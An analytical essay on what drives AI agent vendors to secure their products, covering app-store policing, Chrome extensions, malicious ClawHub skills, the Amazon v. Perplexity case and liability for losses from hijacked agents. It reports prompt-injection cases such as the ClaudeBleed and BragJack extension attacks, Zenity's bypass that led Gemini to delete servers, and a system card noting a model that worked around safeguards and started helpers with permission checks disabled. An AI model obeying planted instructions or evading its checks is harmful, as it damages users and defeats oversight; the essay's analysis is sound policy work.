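The published figures support optimism about market pressure. No law sets a maximum rate of successful prompt injections, yet Anthropic cut its rate in browser tests from 7.43% to zero in one generation of models, with safeguards already in place. Californian and European rules require Anthropic to publish some safety information, but they concern catastrophic and systemic risks, so they are unlikely to explain its work on browser attacks. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, and customers can trust a more secure agent with more valuable work.

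A less flattering reading is that vendors improve what they choose to measure and sell the product in the meantime. Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 while a persistent attacker could still succeed in more than half of its computer-use tests. OpenAI released Atlas in October 2025 but didn't announce the improvements prompted by its AI attacker until December. The Washington researchers found weaknesses in how browsers connect agents to websites, which a score for the model's resistance to planted text doesn't measure.

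Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 fits both readings. It reports the record result on Gray Swan's test, but also that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. In fewer than 0.01% of the cases that Anthropic monitored internally, the model worked around safeguards or started helper agents with permission checks disabled. A company interested only in looking good would have left out these weaknesses. But the model set the record on an outside test while getting worse in a closely related respect, as one would expect if a vendor puts its effort mainly into improving test scores.

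The improvement in models looks real, and consumers get much of it because they use the same models as businesses. There is much weaker evidence that competition improves the rest of the agent or makes vendors wait until a product is secure before selling it. Repeating the Washington tests on today's versions of the same seven products would be the simplest way to find out more. If the agents that could read across sites in February no longer can, vendors are fixing weaknesses that published scores don't measure. If only the refusals have improved, a single injection that gets past the model would still expose everything the browser can reach.

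## Rules set by app stores and platform owners

How much a hijacked agent can reach depends partly on firms other than its vendor, including platform owners. A platform owner controls the store or system through which other firms' software reaches users, as Google does with Android and Chrome. It can review software before listing it and build in technical limits that stop every app from doing certain things. It can also warn developers, rank their products lower in search results, or remove those products.

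Removal from an app store can cost a vendor far more than it would lose from a few cancellations. If all 10 million users in the earlier invented example pay $240 a year, the vendor takes in $2.4 billion. Suppose a month out of the store would cost it 1% of that, or $24 million, in lost sign-ups. The $2 million safeguard would then pay for itself if it made such a removal about 8 percentage points less likely in a given year.

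Reviewing software costs platform owners money, and strict rules drive away some useful products. Owners accept these drawbacks partly to protect their reputation. Someone whose torch app stole their contacts may install fewer apps of any kind, which hurts the store but matters little to the torch app's developer. Platform owners also compete with each other. Apple has reviewed iPhone apps since its store opened in 2008 and advertises its phones as private, while Google began scanning Android apps automatically in 2012 and said in 2015 that people were reviewing them too. Owners also fear that regulators will write the rules if they don't. But users often won't trace a loss back to the store, and a store has little commercial reason to protect people who don't use it.

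### Google's warning about unusual permissions

In August 2017 Google began warning Android developers whose apps asked for a permission that almost no similar app used. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes how the warning worked and what developers did next. The researchers all worked at Google, but they published the comparison that readers need to judge their main result.

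Google first had to decide which apps were similar. Its store categories were too broad, since "Travel and Local" included both navigation and hotel booking apps. The researchers instead used word2vec to give each word a list of 200 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts got similar lists. They gave every app its own made-up word and attached it to the app's title, its category and each sentence of its description, translated into English if necessary. They also added the ten apps most closely related to the app by users' clicks in the store. Two chess apps would get similar lists even if nobody had clicked on one of them yet.

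Google measured how far apart two apps were by cosine distance, which is zero when the lists of numbers representing them point in the same direction. Gmail's nearest neighbour was another email app, at 0.41. A messaging app was 0.68 away and a chess app 0.85. Google compared each app with its 150 to 200 nearest neighbours and at first warned about a permission only if fewer than 1% of them used it. With 200 neighbours, that meant at most one app. In September 2018 Google raised the threshold to 3%.

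Google warned developers about unnecessary permissions in a private report they could read before releasing an app. The warning named the permission and showed how many similar apps had stopped asking for it. It added that users prefer apps with fewer permissions and that "requesting unnecessary permissions can affect your app's visibility on Google Play". Developers could ignore the warning, but it would reappear with the next version. Peddinti, Taft and colleagues (2020), in *Helping Developers with Permission Requests*, explain that Google left the decision to developers because an app might have a feature that its competitors lacked.

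By February 2019, Google had warned the developers of 19,215 apps, and 11,289 of those apps (59%) had dropped at least one permission. Together, those apps had more than 55 billion installs, counting a phone once for each of the apps on it and assuming that everybody updated to the latest version.

The 59% includes apps that dropped any permission, whether or not it was in the warning. Google had questioned 28,446 permissions, and developers removed 5,725 of them, or 20%. So at most 5,725 apps, or 30% of those warned, dropped a permission that Google had questioned. The rest of the 59% dropped only other permissions. The warning may have prompted their developers to review the whole list, or they may have been planning those changes anyway.

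The best evidence on this comes from apps whose developers received no warning:

| Group | Number of apps | Dropped a permission | Permissions dropped per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual request, warned | 19,215 | 59% | 2.7 |
| Unusual request, not warned | About 12,000 | 45% | 1.7 |
| No unusual request | Over 1 million | 9% | 0.3 |

The middle group is the right comparison, because its apps also made unusual requests but their developers didn't receive the report containing the warning. The warning seems to have raised the share of apps dropping a permission by 14 percentage points, or about 2,700 apps. Roughly three quarters of the warned apps that dropped a permission would probably have done so anyway, so the warning doesn't account for most of the 55 billion installs.

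Even the 14 points may be too high, because Google sent the report to developers who had submitted their apps for testing, and they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Still, the warned apps were about as popular as the others and dropped individual permissions more often, so the warning very probably had some effect.

It is harder to say whether developers were responding to the hint about visibility or to the news that their competitors managed without the permission, because every warning contained both. Google could have tested this by leaving the hint out of half the warnings. Developers also seem to have dropped mainly the permissions they could easily do without. They dropped the permission to see the accounts on a phone in 65% of the cases where Google questioned it, but the camera permission in only 7%.

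### The limits on call logs and text messages

Google was much stricter about call logs and text messages. In October 2018 it announced that, with some exceptions, only the app a user had chosen for making calls or sending texts could ask for access to this data. Early in 2019 it began removing apps that didn't comply, and it later reported that the number of apps with this access had fallen by 98%.

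That is Google's own figure, and there is no comparison group. But a fall of that size, in exactly what the rule covered and just after it took effect, is hard to explain by anything other than the rule. The rule worked far better than the warning because developers who ignored it would lose access to the store. It also restricted some honest developers. Google at first refused an exception to Tasker, an app for automating phone tasks, and granted one after Tasker's users protested.

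Google had all three reasons to act. That spring, Android users had discovered that Facebook was keeping records of their calls and texts. The iPhone didn't let ordinary apps read such records. Google announced the limits in the same post where it admitted that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed private profile data. The Wall Street Journal reported that day that Google had known about the flaw for months and kept quiet, partly because it feared regulators. These facts don't show which reason mattered most.

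### Harmful extensions in the Chrome Web Store

Google also runs the main store for browser extensions, small programs that add features such as ad blocking. Many extensions can read and change every page the user visits. Google reviews them before listing them, but with much worse results.

Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, collected 366,617 extensions over four years, along with the labels that Google publishes when it removes one. They wrote a program to group extensions that behave alike. The groups in which Google had removed at least one member contained 100,957 extensions. Google had removed 72% of these and developers had withdrawn 11%, but 17,021 were still available in March 2024. About 86% closely resembled an extension that Google had already vetted and taken down.

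Google was slow to remove the extensions in these groups. The median one lasted 581 days, and only 13% of removals came within a month. Google's policy is to suspend repeat offenders, but the researchers found 663 publishers who still had a suspect extension in the store after Google had removed several of their others.

These figures make the store sound more dangerous than it was. In the 65 largest groups, 83% of the extensions only put wallpaper on new tabs. Many broke a rule against near-duplicates, but Google introduced it only in June 2021, so some weren't breaking it for part of their 581 days. The program also missorted 17% of 220 test pairs. The median for extensions that Google labelled as malware, 282 days, is more worrying. Google does find malware that others haven't seen, since 95% of these extensions were missing from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus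 programs.

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) estimates that malicious extensions had 280 million users over about three years, counting a person once for each extension they installed. AdGuard's summary of the results, *Google is failing miserably at weeding out bad extensions, new research indicates*, reports that the average malicious extension stayed listed for 380 days. AdGuard makes an ad blocker and has disputes with Google, but the figure is consistent with the median that Moreno and colleagues found.

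Extensions with security flaws stayed in the store even longer, at 1,248 days on average, compared with 1,152 for harmless ones. Hsu and colleagues found that half of the extensions researchers had shown to be vulnerable in 2021 were still listed and unrepaired two years later. Their developers were probably not criminals, but many had lost interest, as 60% of all extensions in the store had never received an update. A warning like the one on Android might not have reached these developers, but Google could have delisted their extensions.

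Microsoft did no better with extensions for its Edge browser. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) found 11 malicious extensions that had stayed in Microsoft's store for an average of 551 days after Google removed their Chrome versions as malware. The researchers reported seven extensions in December 2025, and Microsoft confirmed and removed five within a day, so it could evidently recognise the malware quickly once it was reported. Google publishes its reasons for some removals, and Microsoft could have checked those against its own store with little effort.

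### What Manifest V3 changed

Better review isn't enough if an extension can change after it's approved. For *Botnet in the Browser* (2017), researchers submitted an extension that took commands from their server, which they disconnected during review. They report that Chrome's mostly automated process approved it quickly.

Google's main technical answer was Manifest V3, a new set of rules for building extensions, which it released in November 2020. They require an extension to include all its code in the package Google reviews, and forbid it from downloading more later. The extension can still fetch data, though, and that data can control what the built-in code does.

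Malware authors adapted to Manifest V3. Moreno and colleagues found that 40% of the extensions Google had labelled as malware used it, a higher share than among extensions removed for other reasons. This doesn't prove that the new rules failed, because Google stopped accepting new extensions under the old rules in January 2022, so new malware had to use Manifest V3. It would be more useful to compare the share of new extensions that turned out to be malicious before and after the change. By July 2023 Google had postponed its deadline several times, and almost 62% of extensions still used the old version.

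Manifest V3 also restricted how extensions block network requests, which weakened ad blockers. Google earns most of its money from advertising. Extensions could still watch the requests they could no longer block, so critics doubted that the restriction was about privacy.

Attackers have since targeted extensions that people already trust. In December 2024 they sent developers emails that seemed to come from the Chrome Web Store. An employee of Cyberhaven, a security company, fell for one, which let the attackers publish a malicious version of the company's extension that passed Google's review. The campaign hijacked at least 35 extensions with about 2.6 million users. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) lists the campaign among its sources. A year later, thieves published a malicious version of Trust Wallet's extension and stole about $8.5 million in cryptocurrency.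 Manifest V3 requires all of an extension's code to be in the package, but reviewers still have to spot a few malicious lines in an otherwise legitimate extension.

In 2026 the security firm LayerX found 30 fake AI assistants in the Chrome Web Store, with 260,000 users in total, according to eSecurity Planet's *260K Users Exposed in AI Extension Scam*. The extensions displayed pages from the attackers' servers, so the attackers could change what the extensions did without submitting anything new to Google. Because such threats keep changing, software can't easily learn to recognise them from old examples, a problem that *It’s not Easy* (2025) examines.

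An extension may keep running after it is removed from the store. Koi Security's *A Month of Malware in the Chrome Web Store* warned that extensions stay in users' browsers after Google delists them. Moreno and colleagues report that Chrome has disabled delisted extensions labelled as malware since version 117, released in 2023. Both may be right, because Chaudhry and colleagues found that 72% of extensions removed from the Chrome store had no published reason for removal, and Chrome may not disable those. Chaudhry and colleagues also found 104 extensions that returned to the store at some point despite a malware label.

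### Why Google did better on Android

The contrast is partly because the studies looked at different groups. The Android warning went mostly to legitimate businesses, which could easily remove a permission. The Chrome studies tracked spammers and thieves, who can abandon an account and open another. Android has malware too, and a fair comparison would measure how long malware stays in each store.

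Permissions are also more useful for spotting malicious Android apps than malicious browser extensions, because an unnecessary request often stands out on Android. Extensions such as ad blockers, translators and grammar checkers all need to read web pages, so a malicious grammar checker's permissions would look normal beside those of its peers.

Revenue and competition probably matter as well. Google takes a share of what Android users spend on apps, but it has earned nothing directly from Chrome extensions since it stopped handling payments for them around 2020. A phone buyer who distrusts Android can choose an iPhone. Someone who leaves Chrome for Brave or Opera can still install extensions from Google's store, so a scandal involving the store gives those browsers little advantage.

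Moreno and colleagues conclude that the Chrome store doesn't seem to search for extensions similar to those it has already removed. Lack of technology is the least convincing explanation, because Google had been comparing millions of Android apps by similarity since 2017. It could have built a similar system for Chrome, but presumably had less reason to.

### Add-on stores for agents

An agent vendor can also be a platform owner. Many agents accept skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, for doing a task. Others use connectors, which link the agent to a service such as a calendar. The vendor or another firm may run a store for these skills or connectors, and that store needs policing for the same reasons as Google's.

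ClawHub, the main store for OpenClaw skills, has the worst record so far. Koi Security checked 2,857 skills there in early 2026 and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. By 5 February another security firm, Antiy, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The skills stole passwords, cryptocurrency and the keys to other online services. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old account, with no proof of identity.

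*ASTELD* (2026) reports that a later scan by Bitdefender found at least 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, about 8%. This doesn't show an improvement on the earlier 12%, because the two firms used different methods and the store had almost quadrupled in size. *SoK* (2026) reports that a separate audit by the security firm Snyk found at least one security flaw in 36.8% of skills, though a flawed skill isn't necessarily malicious.

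Skills are harder to review than extensions because the attack can be in plain English. A reviewer can search code for commands that send passwords to a stranger, but a malicious skill may instead contain a written instruction for the agent to send them, in a paragraph that looks like a setup guide. *SoK* reports that 91% of malicious skills contained prompt injection. The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings, which makes an expert user's warning less likely to reach anyone else.

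ClawHub announced scanning by VirusTotal within a week of Koi's report, so the bad publicity very likely prompted this. By July it had added a scanner from Nvidia and five checks by a language model, such as whether a skill's instructions go beyond its stated purpose, according to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026). SkillsMP, another store, provided no such results for its skills. Adding scanners doesn't settle whether a skill is safe, because they often contradict one another, which is the subject of *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). The store then has to decide which to believe, and a cautious rule will block many harmless skills.

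A store could use Google's method for Android to compare the access each skill requests with that of similar skills, and question why a recipe planner needs to read email. The Android results suggest making skills pass this check before they are listed, rather than only recommending changes. Checking publishers' identities would also have made it harder for twelve people to publish 1,184 malicious skills, though a determined criminal could still use someone else's name.

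### Who polices the vendor

A vendor that polices its add-ons well can still sell an insecure agent. Whether any platform owner can act against that agent depends on how it reaches its users. Claude in Chrome is an extension with more than seven million downloads from Google's store, according to AI Central's *Open Sesame*. OpenAI launched an extension for Codex, its programming agent, in May 2026. Google could remove either extension. Comet and Atlas are browsers that people can download from the vendor's website, so on a laptop no store has to approve them. OpenAI's Dots run on computers that OpenAI provides, where neither Microsoft nor Apple can set limits.

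Services have some power over the agents that connect to them. Since 2019, Google has required many companies that want access to Gmail through its official channel to pass an outside security assessment, which it initially estimated would cost $15,000 to $75,000 or more. This is the closest thing to a platform owner inspecting agent vendors. But the assessment mainly covers ordinary security practices, such as how a company stores data, so a company could pass it and still sell an agent that follows instructions in a malicious email. An agent that opens Gmail in a browser where the user is already logged in doesn't need the official channel.

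Browser makers also affect agents' security through the other extensions they allow. In May 2026 a researcher disclosed a flaw in Claude for Chrome, known as ClaudeBleed. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that another extension could pretend to be Claude's website and give the agent instructions. The agent couldn't reliably tell these from its user's requests, so it might read mail or act in the user's accounts. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions* reports that the researcher considered Anthropic's first fix incomplete, because an attacker could still switch the agent into a mode that skipped clear approval prompts.

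In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described an attack that worked on agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon as well as on Claude in Chrome. A malicious extension that stays in the store for 282 days is therefore more dangerous than it used to be, because it no longer needs wide access of its own if it can use an agent's. Only the store's owner can keep such an extension out of the store, though Anthropic can make its agent harder to fool.

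### Amazon against Perplexity

Websites can also put pressure on vendors by refusing to serve their agents. Amazon tried this with Perplexity's Comet, and the dispute reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. According to the court's ruling in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products couldn't use its shop, but Comet shopped there anyway. Browsers normally identify themselves to each site with a line of text, and Perplexity chose not to use one that would have revealed the agent and let Amazon block it.

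Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet agent in November 2025 under a federal law against computer hacking and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon's site, but the appeals court suspended that order and then set it aside on 4 August. Comet sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the site but never contact Amazon's servers. The court therefore concluded that the user entered Amazon's computers, with the agent as a tool. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet.

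Amazon argued that Comet was a security risk, but the judges found Amazon's evidence weak. Only one of the risks that its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity argued that it had dealt with the risks and that the expert hadn't fully reproduced them. The judges were weighing the harm to Amazon, so their view doesn't show that Comet is safe for its users.

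The ruling leaves websites other options. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still set terms of service for its customers, and it didn't decide whether other legal claims might succeed. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists several, such as interference with contracts and circumvention of copyright protection. But enforcing terms of service means punishing customers for their choice of agent, which few shops will want to do.

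The law firm also advises vendors to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. That favours agents that work inside the user's browser, like Comet, over agents that run on the vendor's computers, like Dots. The favoured design may be less secure, because a hijacked agent on a separate computer can't reach the user's files and open tabs.

A victory for Amazon might not have made agents any safer either. Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself and stay off its site, and would have kept out a secure agent too. A website that wanted better security could admit any agent that identified itself and had passed an independent test. Vendors whose agents failed would then lose sales. This works only if agents identify themselves truthfully, and the ruling has weakened one legal threat against those that don't.

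### When the platform owner sells its own agent

Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and it sells advertising on its site that a rival's agent can ignore. It also complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method for a customer, which a shop would not normally go to court to prevent. Amazon may have been worried about security too, but it had good commercial reasons to keep Comet out whether or not Comet was secure.

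Other platform owners have the same conflict. Google decides whether Claude and Codex may stay in the Chrome store while it promotes Gemini inside Chrome. Meta changed WhatsApp's rules to ban rival general-purpose chatbots from January 2026 but kept its own assistant there. Meta said the chatbots strained its systems, but Italy's competition authority ordered it to suspend the ban in Italy. Fear of regulators can therefore also make a platform owner more lenient. Google risks blame from a privacy regulator if it lists an insecure agent and from a competition regulator if it removes one.

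A platform owner's rule is more likely to be about security if it also applies to the owner's own product. If Google required every agent in Chrome to keep one website's content away from another's, and held Gemini to the same standard, the rule would probably be about security. Gemini did not meet that standard in the Washington tests.

Google reviews Anthropic's Chrome extension before users can install it, but no rival or store has to approve Gemini before Google builds it into the browser. Platform owners' agents need that scrutiny too. Notebookcheck reported that when Zenity attacked five AI browsers in August, it quickly got past safeguards in Edge and in Gemini in Chrome that were meant to keep the agent away from the user's own machine. Gemini then deleted live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, and Edge corrupted a database.

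## Liability for users' losses

Liability is a legal duty to compensate people for losses that one's product or conduct caused. It can give a vendor a reason to prevent losses that don't reduce its sales. If a criminal used Zenity's attack to make Gemini delete a customer's servers, for example, liability law would determine whether Google had to pay for the damage.

In the earlier invented example, a $2 million safeguard prevents 8,000 incidents a year, and each incident costs the vendor $50 in lost revenue. Let q be the share of victims who win compensation and A the average award. The vendor then has a financial reason to add the safeguard if

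8,000 × ($50 + q × A) > $2 million,

which means that q × A has to be more than $200. If successful victims recover the full $1,000 of harm, more than one victim in five has to succeed.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a vendor pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes apply Judge Learned Hand's 1947 test, which treats a precaution as necessary if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The safeguard costs $2 million and prevents $8 million of harm, so a vendor that left it out would be negligent and would owe compensation for the 8,000 incidents it would have prevented. A vendor that included the safeguard would owe nothing for the 2,000 incidents that still happened.

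Under strict liability, the vendor pays for the harm however careful it was. It would owe $2 million for the remaining 2,000 incidents, so it would also buy the $500,000 safeguard that halves them. A perfectly informed court applying negligence would reach the same result, because that safeguard prevents $1 million of harm. Real courts seldom know what an untried precaution would have achieved, and tend to look at what other firms do. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that negligence therefore pushes AI developers only towards well-established safety practices, while strict liability also rewards them for finding better ones. The difference matters for prompt injection, which established practices don't reliably stop.

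American law is stricter about products that depart from their design, such as a cracked bottle, than about flaws in the design itself. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that influential guidance for judges, published in 1998, moved design flaws to a test resembling negligence, in which courts weigh a product's risk against its usefulness. Vulnerability to prompt injection is a design flaw because every copy of an agent shares it. Even if a court treated the agent as a product, the victim would probably have to show that the vendor could reasonably have built a safer one.

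### How software sellers avoid paying

A vendor's first protection is its contract with the user. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all actions Claude takes for them, and put their use of the service "SOLELY AT YOUR OWN RISK". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) offer its services "as is" and disclaim any warranty that users' content will be secure. Both companies cap what they owe a user at $100 or the user's recent fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic counts six months of fees and OpenAI counts twelve, so someone on a $20-a-month plan could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI. xAI's April 2026 terms for Grok also include a cap, according to Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI vendors' consumer terms.

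The vendor in the invented example would buy the safeguard under a $240 cap only if more than five in six victims won the full amount. It wouldn't buy the safeguard under a $120 cap even if every victim won.

OpenAI also sends most disputes to private arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening the account, and it bans class actions. Users may still go to a small claims court, but few people will spend a day there over $240. Anthropic asks users to cover its costs if their use of Claude leads to a claim, whereas OpenAI asks this only of businesses. If Claude leaked a friend's letters and the friend sued, Anthropic could in principle bill the user.

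Both companies acknowledge that the law limits such terms. California doesn't let a firm exclude liability for its own fraud or deliberate injury, and European countries restrict unfair consumer terms more broadly. OpenAI has separate terms for users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. The cap doesn't bind the friend with the leaked letters, because the friend never agreed to any terms.

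The friend would still face the economic loss rule, which in many American states stops people from suing for negligence when they have lost only money. In 2009 a federal appeals court applied the Massachusetts version of the rule to reject negligence claims by banks that lost money after hackers stole card data from the retailer TJX. But in 2018 Pennsylvania's highest court let employees of the hospital group UPMC sue for negligence over their stolen personal data. An emptied bank account is a purely financial loss, so the outcome of a negligence claim could depend on the state.

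Victims also have to prove what caused the loss. Someone who loses money in June must show that the criminal used a bank statement the agent leaked in March, and didn't buy the same details after a breach somewhere else. The best evidence is probably in the vendor's records. A California law in force from January 2026 prevents AI developers from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

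Software companies can sometimes be sued for harm. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed how fast a phone was moving, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. Hyperdimensional treats the case as a crack in software's "liability wall". But the case involved deaths, and a passenger had opened the app shortly before the crash, whereas victims of a hijacked agent seldom have a case that clear.

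### What cash machines showed

Payment fraud is the best evidence of what happens when the law moves losses from customers to companies. American banks had to refund disputed cash withdrawals and British banks seldom did, yet British banks suffered more fraud. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) describes a clerk at one British bank who issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank didn't believe the customer's complaints, and discovered the theft only because the clerk confessed.

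English banks mistook thefts by branch staff for carelessness by customers. They reasoned that a fault in their computers would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country, whereas most happened near the customer's home or work. But thefts by staff at the local branch also happen near the customer's home, so each one made the banks more confident in their systems. An agent vendor could similarly blame a user for a hijacked purchase, because its records would show that the purchase came from the user's own agent, logged in to the user's own account.

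Refunding customers didn't lead to much cheating. Anderson cites an estimate that false claims cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year, and says the refund rule encouraged banks to develop encryption and install cameras.

Anderson was advising customers who were suing British banks, and drew on interviews with former bank employees and criminals. This is good evidence of how frauds happened, but weaker evidence of how much the refund rule contributed to the difference between the countries. Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* also draws on the principle from legal theory that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk.

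In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore looks for the same pattern in losses that Americans reported to the FBI. In 2023, people reported losing $628 million to crimes for which banks and other intermediaries are usually liable, such as card fraud, and $11.5 billion to crimes for which they usually aren't, such as investment scams. Between 2021 and 2023, the first total fell by about 31% and the second rose by 72%.

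Moore believes that banks control the frauds they have to pay for, and that criminals move to the frauds banks don't have to pay for. This is plausible, but the two kinds of fraud differ in other ways. An investment scam can take someone's life savings, while card fraud is limited by the card's limit. People whose bank has refunded them also have less reason to report a loss to the FBI.

Moore's own experience is closer to what an agent's user might face. After a misunderstanding with his wife, he paid a scammer $789.99 through PayPal. He reported it the next evening, and PayPal closed the case 18 minutes later because he had made the payment himself. That was true, so PayPal had no obligation to investigate further. A user whose agent made the payment may have their case closed for the same reason.

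### The 2015 shift in card fraud losses

American card networks came closer to running an experiment in October 2015, when they changed who bore the loss from counterfeit cards used in shops. Until then, the bank that issued the card generally bore it. Afterwards, the shop bore it if the bank had issued a chip card and the shop couldn't read chips. A chip card is very hard to counterfeit because it generates a new code for each payment, whereas a criminal can copy a magnetic stripe. No law required the change, which the networks had announced in 2011 and 2012.

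Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, found that shops' fraud losses on in-person payments of the kind that customers sign for rose sixfold as a share of sales. A shop lost more than $9 on every $10,000 of magnetic-stripe sales and about 2 cents on every $10,000 of chip sales. A shop with $1 million a year in magnetic-stripe sales could therefore save about $900 a year by accepting chips. The figures for the first year come from the Federal Reserve (2018):

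| American card payments | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person spending that used a chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Counterfeit card fraud | $3.0 billion | $2.6 billion |
| All in-person card fraud | $3.7 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Remote card fraud, mostly online | $3.4 billion | $4.6 billion |
| All card fraud | $7.1 billion | $7.5 billion |

The shift very probably sped up the adoption of chips. The timing fits, and the cost fell on the shops that hadn't adopted them. Other events also encouraged adoption, including the theft of some 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013 and President Obama's 2014 order that government cards use chips. Adoption would probably have been faster without delays in certifying new terminals, which left some shops liable even after they had bought the equipment.

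The effect on fraud is less clear. Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) counts only shops that had chip terminals, so it misses criminals who moved to shops without them. PYMNTS's *Visa* reports that total counterfeit losses fell by 48%.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City later calculated counterfeit fraud rates for debit cards. On networks that traditionally ask for a PIN, the rate fell from $3.20 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $1.70 in 2021. On networks that traditionally relied on signatures, such as Visa and Mastercard, it went from $9.00 to $9.10 over the same period. Criminals could still copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a fake card and damage the fake card's chip so that the terminal would read the stripe instead.

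Criminals look for places that are still unprotected, as they did in Australia. Card networks there shifted losses to shops without chip terminals in 2013 and 2014, but cash machines had until the end of 2016 to accept chips. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) reports that counterfeit fraud rose after the shops' deadlines, because criminals used the cash machines, and then fell sharply in 2017.

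Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found that the online fraud rate on debit cards rose faster in the two years before the American shift than in the two years after it, which is evidence against blaming the shift for the rise in online fraud.

### Who pays when an agent is hijacked

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy headphones for up to $100. An attacker has planted text in a product review that leads the agent to order a $600 phone from a genuine shop instead and send it to the attacker's address. Who bears the loss depends mostly on how the agent paid.

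US federal law limits the user's loss on an unauthorised credit card purchase to $50, and card networks usually waive even that. The user authorised headphones, not a phone, but the shop saw an ordinary order from a customer's account. The bank will probably refund a good customer without deciding whether the purchase was authorised, and then try to recover the money from the shop. Hayashi explains that American shops generally bear fraud losses on online card payments. The bank bears the loss instead if the payment went through 3D Secure, an extra check such as a one-time password.

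American rules for debit cards and bank transfers are riskier for the user. They normally limit the loss from unauthorised payments to $50 if the customer reports a lost card within two business days of noticing, and to $500 after that. But under official guidance, a customer who lends a card to a relative or colleague is fully liable if that person spends more than agreed, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A bank could argue that a user who gave an agent the login is in the same position. The rules were written for people rather than software, so it isn't clear that the bank would win.

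Britain has separate rules for authorised and unauthorised payments. Suppose the planted text made the agent transfer £600 straight to the attacker. If the transfer was unauthorised, the user's bank normally has to refund it by the end of the next business day, unless the user was grossly negligent. If it was authorised, rules in force since October 2024 may apply, under which banks reimburse customers tricked by a fraudster into making a transfer. The limit is £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks each pay half. But those rules cover customers who were deceived, and here the fraudster deceived only the agent. The user could get no refund under either set of rules if the bank says that the agent had permission and that nobody tricked the user.

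Payment companies are designing schemes for purchases made by agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent prove its identity to a shop, and Mastercard's Agent Pay gives registered agents their own payment credentials. American Express made a liability commitment covering agents' purchases in April 2026. Google's AP2 keeps signed records of what the user asked for. If the user had signed an instruction to buy headphones for up to $100, the record would show that the instruction didn't cover the phone. But if the planted text had led the agent to a fake shop selling headphones for $95, the same record would make the fraudulent purchase look like what the user had asked for.

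| How the agent pays | Does the user get the money back? | Who bears the loss after a refund? |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | Probably | Usually the shop, or the bank after a 3D Secure check |
| US debit card or transfer | Doubtful if the user gave the agent access | The bank or the shop |
| UK transfer, unauthorised | Yes, unless grossly negligent | The user's bank |
| UK transfer, authorised | Uncertain, because nobody deceived the user | Both banks, half each |

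The agent vendor doesn't appear in the last column. Once the bank has refunded the $600, the user has nothing left to claim from the vendor and less reason to cancel the subscription, so the refund can further weaken the vendor's incentive to prevent the next attack. The shop has lost a phone, but it has no contract with the vendor and may not know that an agent placed the order. If the shop or the bank did sue, it could run into the economic loss rule, as TJX's banks did.

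Card networks could, without a new law, make a vendor pay for disputed purchases if its agent hadn't obtained a signed approval of the exact item and price, much as they shifted liability to shops without chip terminals. That rule would work because anyone can check whether a signature exists. It would do nothing about leaked letters, and an agent's general resistance to planted text is much harder for a network to check.

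### Europe's new product liability law

The EU has rewritten its product liability law to cover software, including AI that runs on the vendor's servers. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An agent released earlier may come under it after a substantial update. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but it covers an agent that a company offers for free while profiting from users' data.

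Victims have to prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the vendor was careless. A vendor can't exclude this liability in its terms or reduce it because a hacker was also to blame. It is also liable for failing to supply security updates. Countries may let vendors escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific knowledge, but prompt injection is so well known that this defence would be hard to use.

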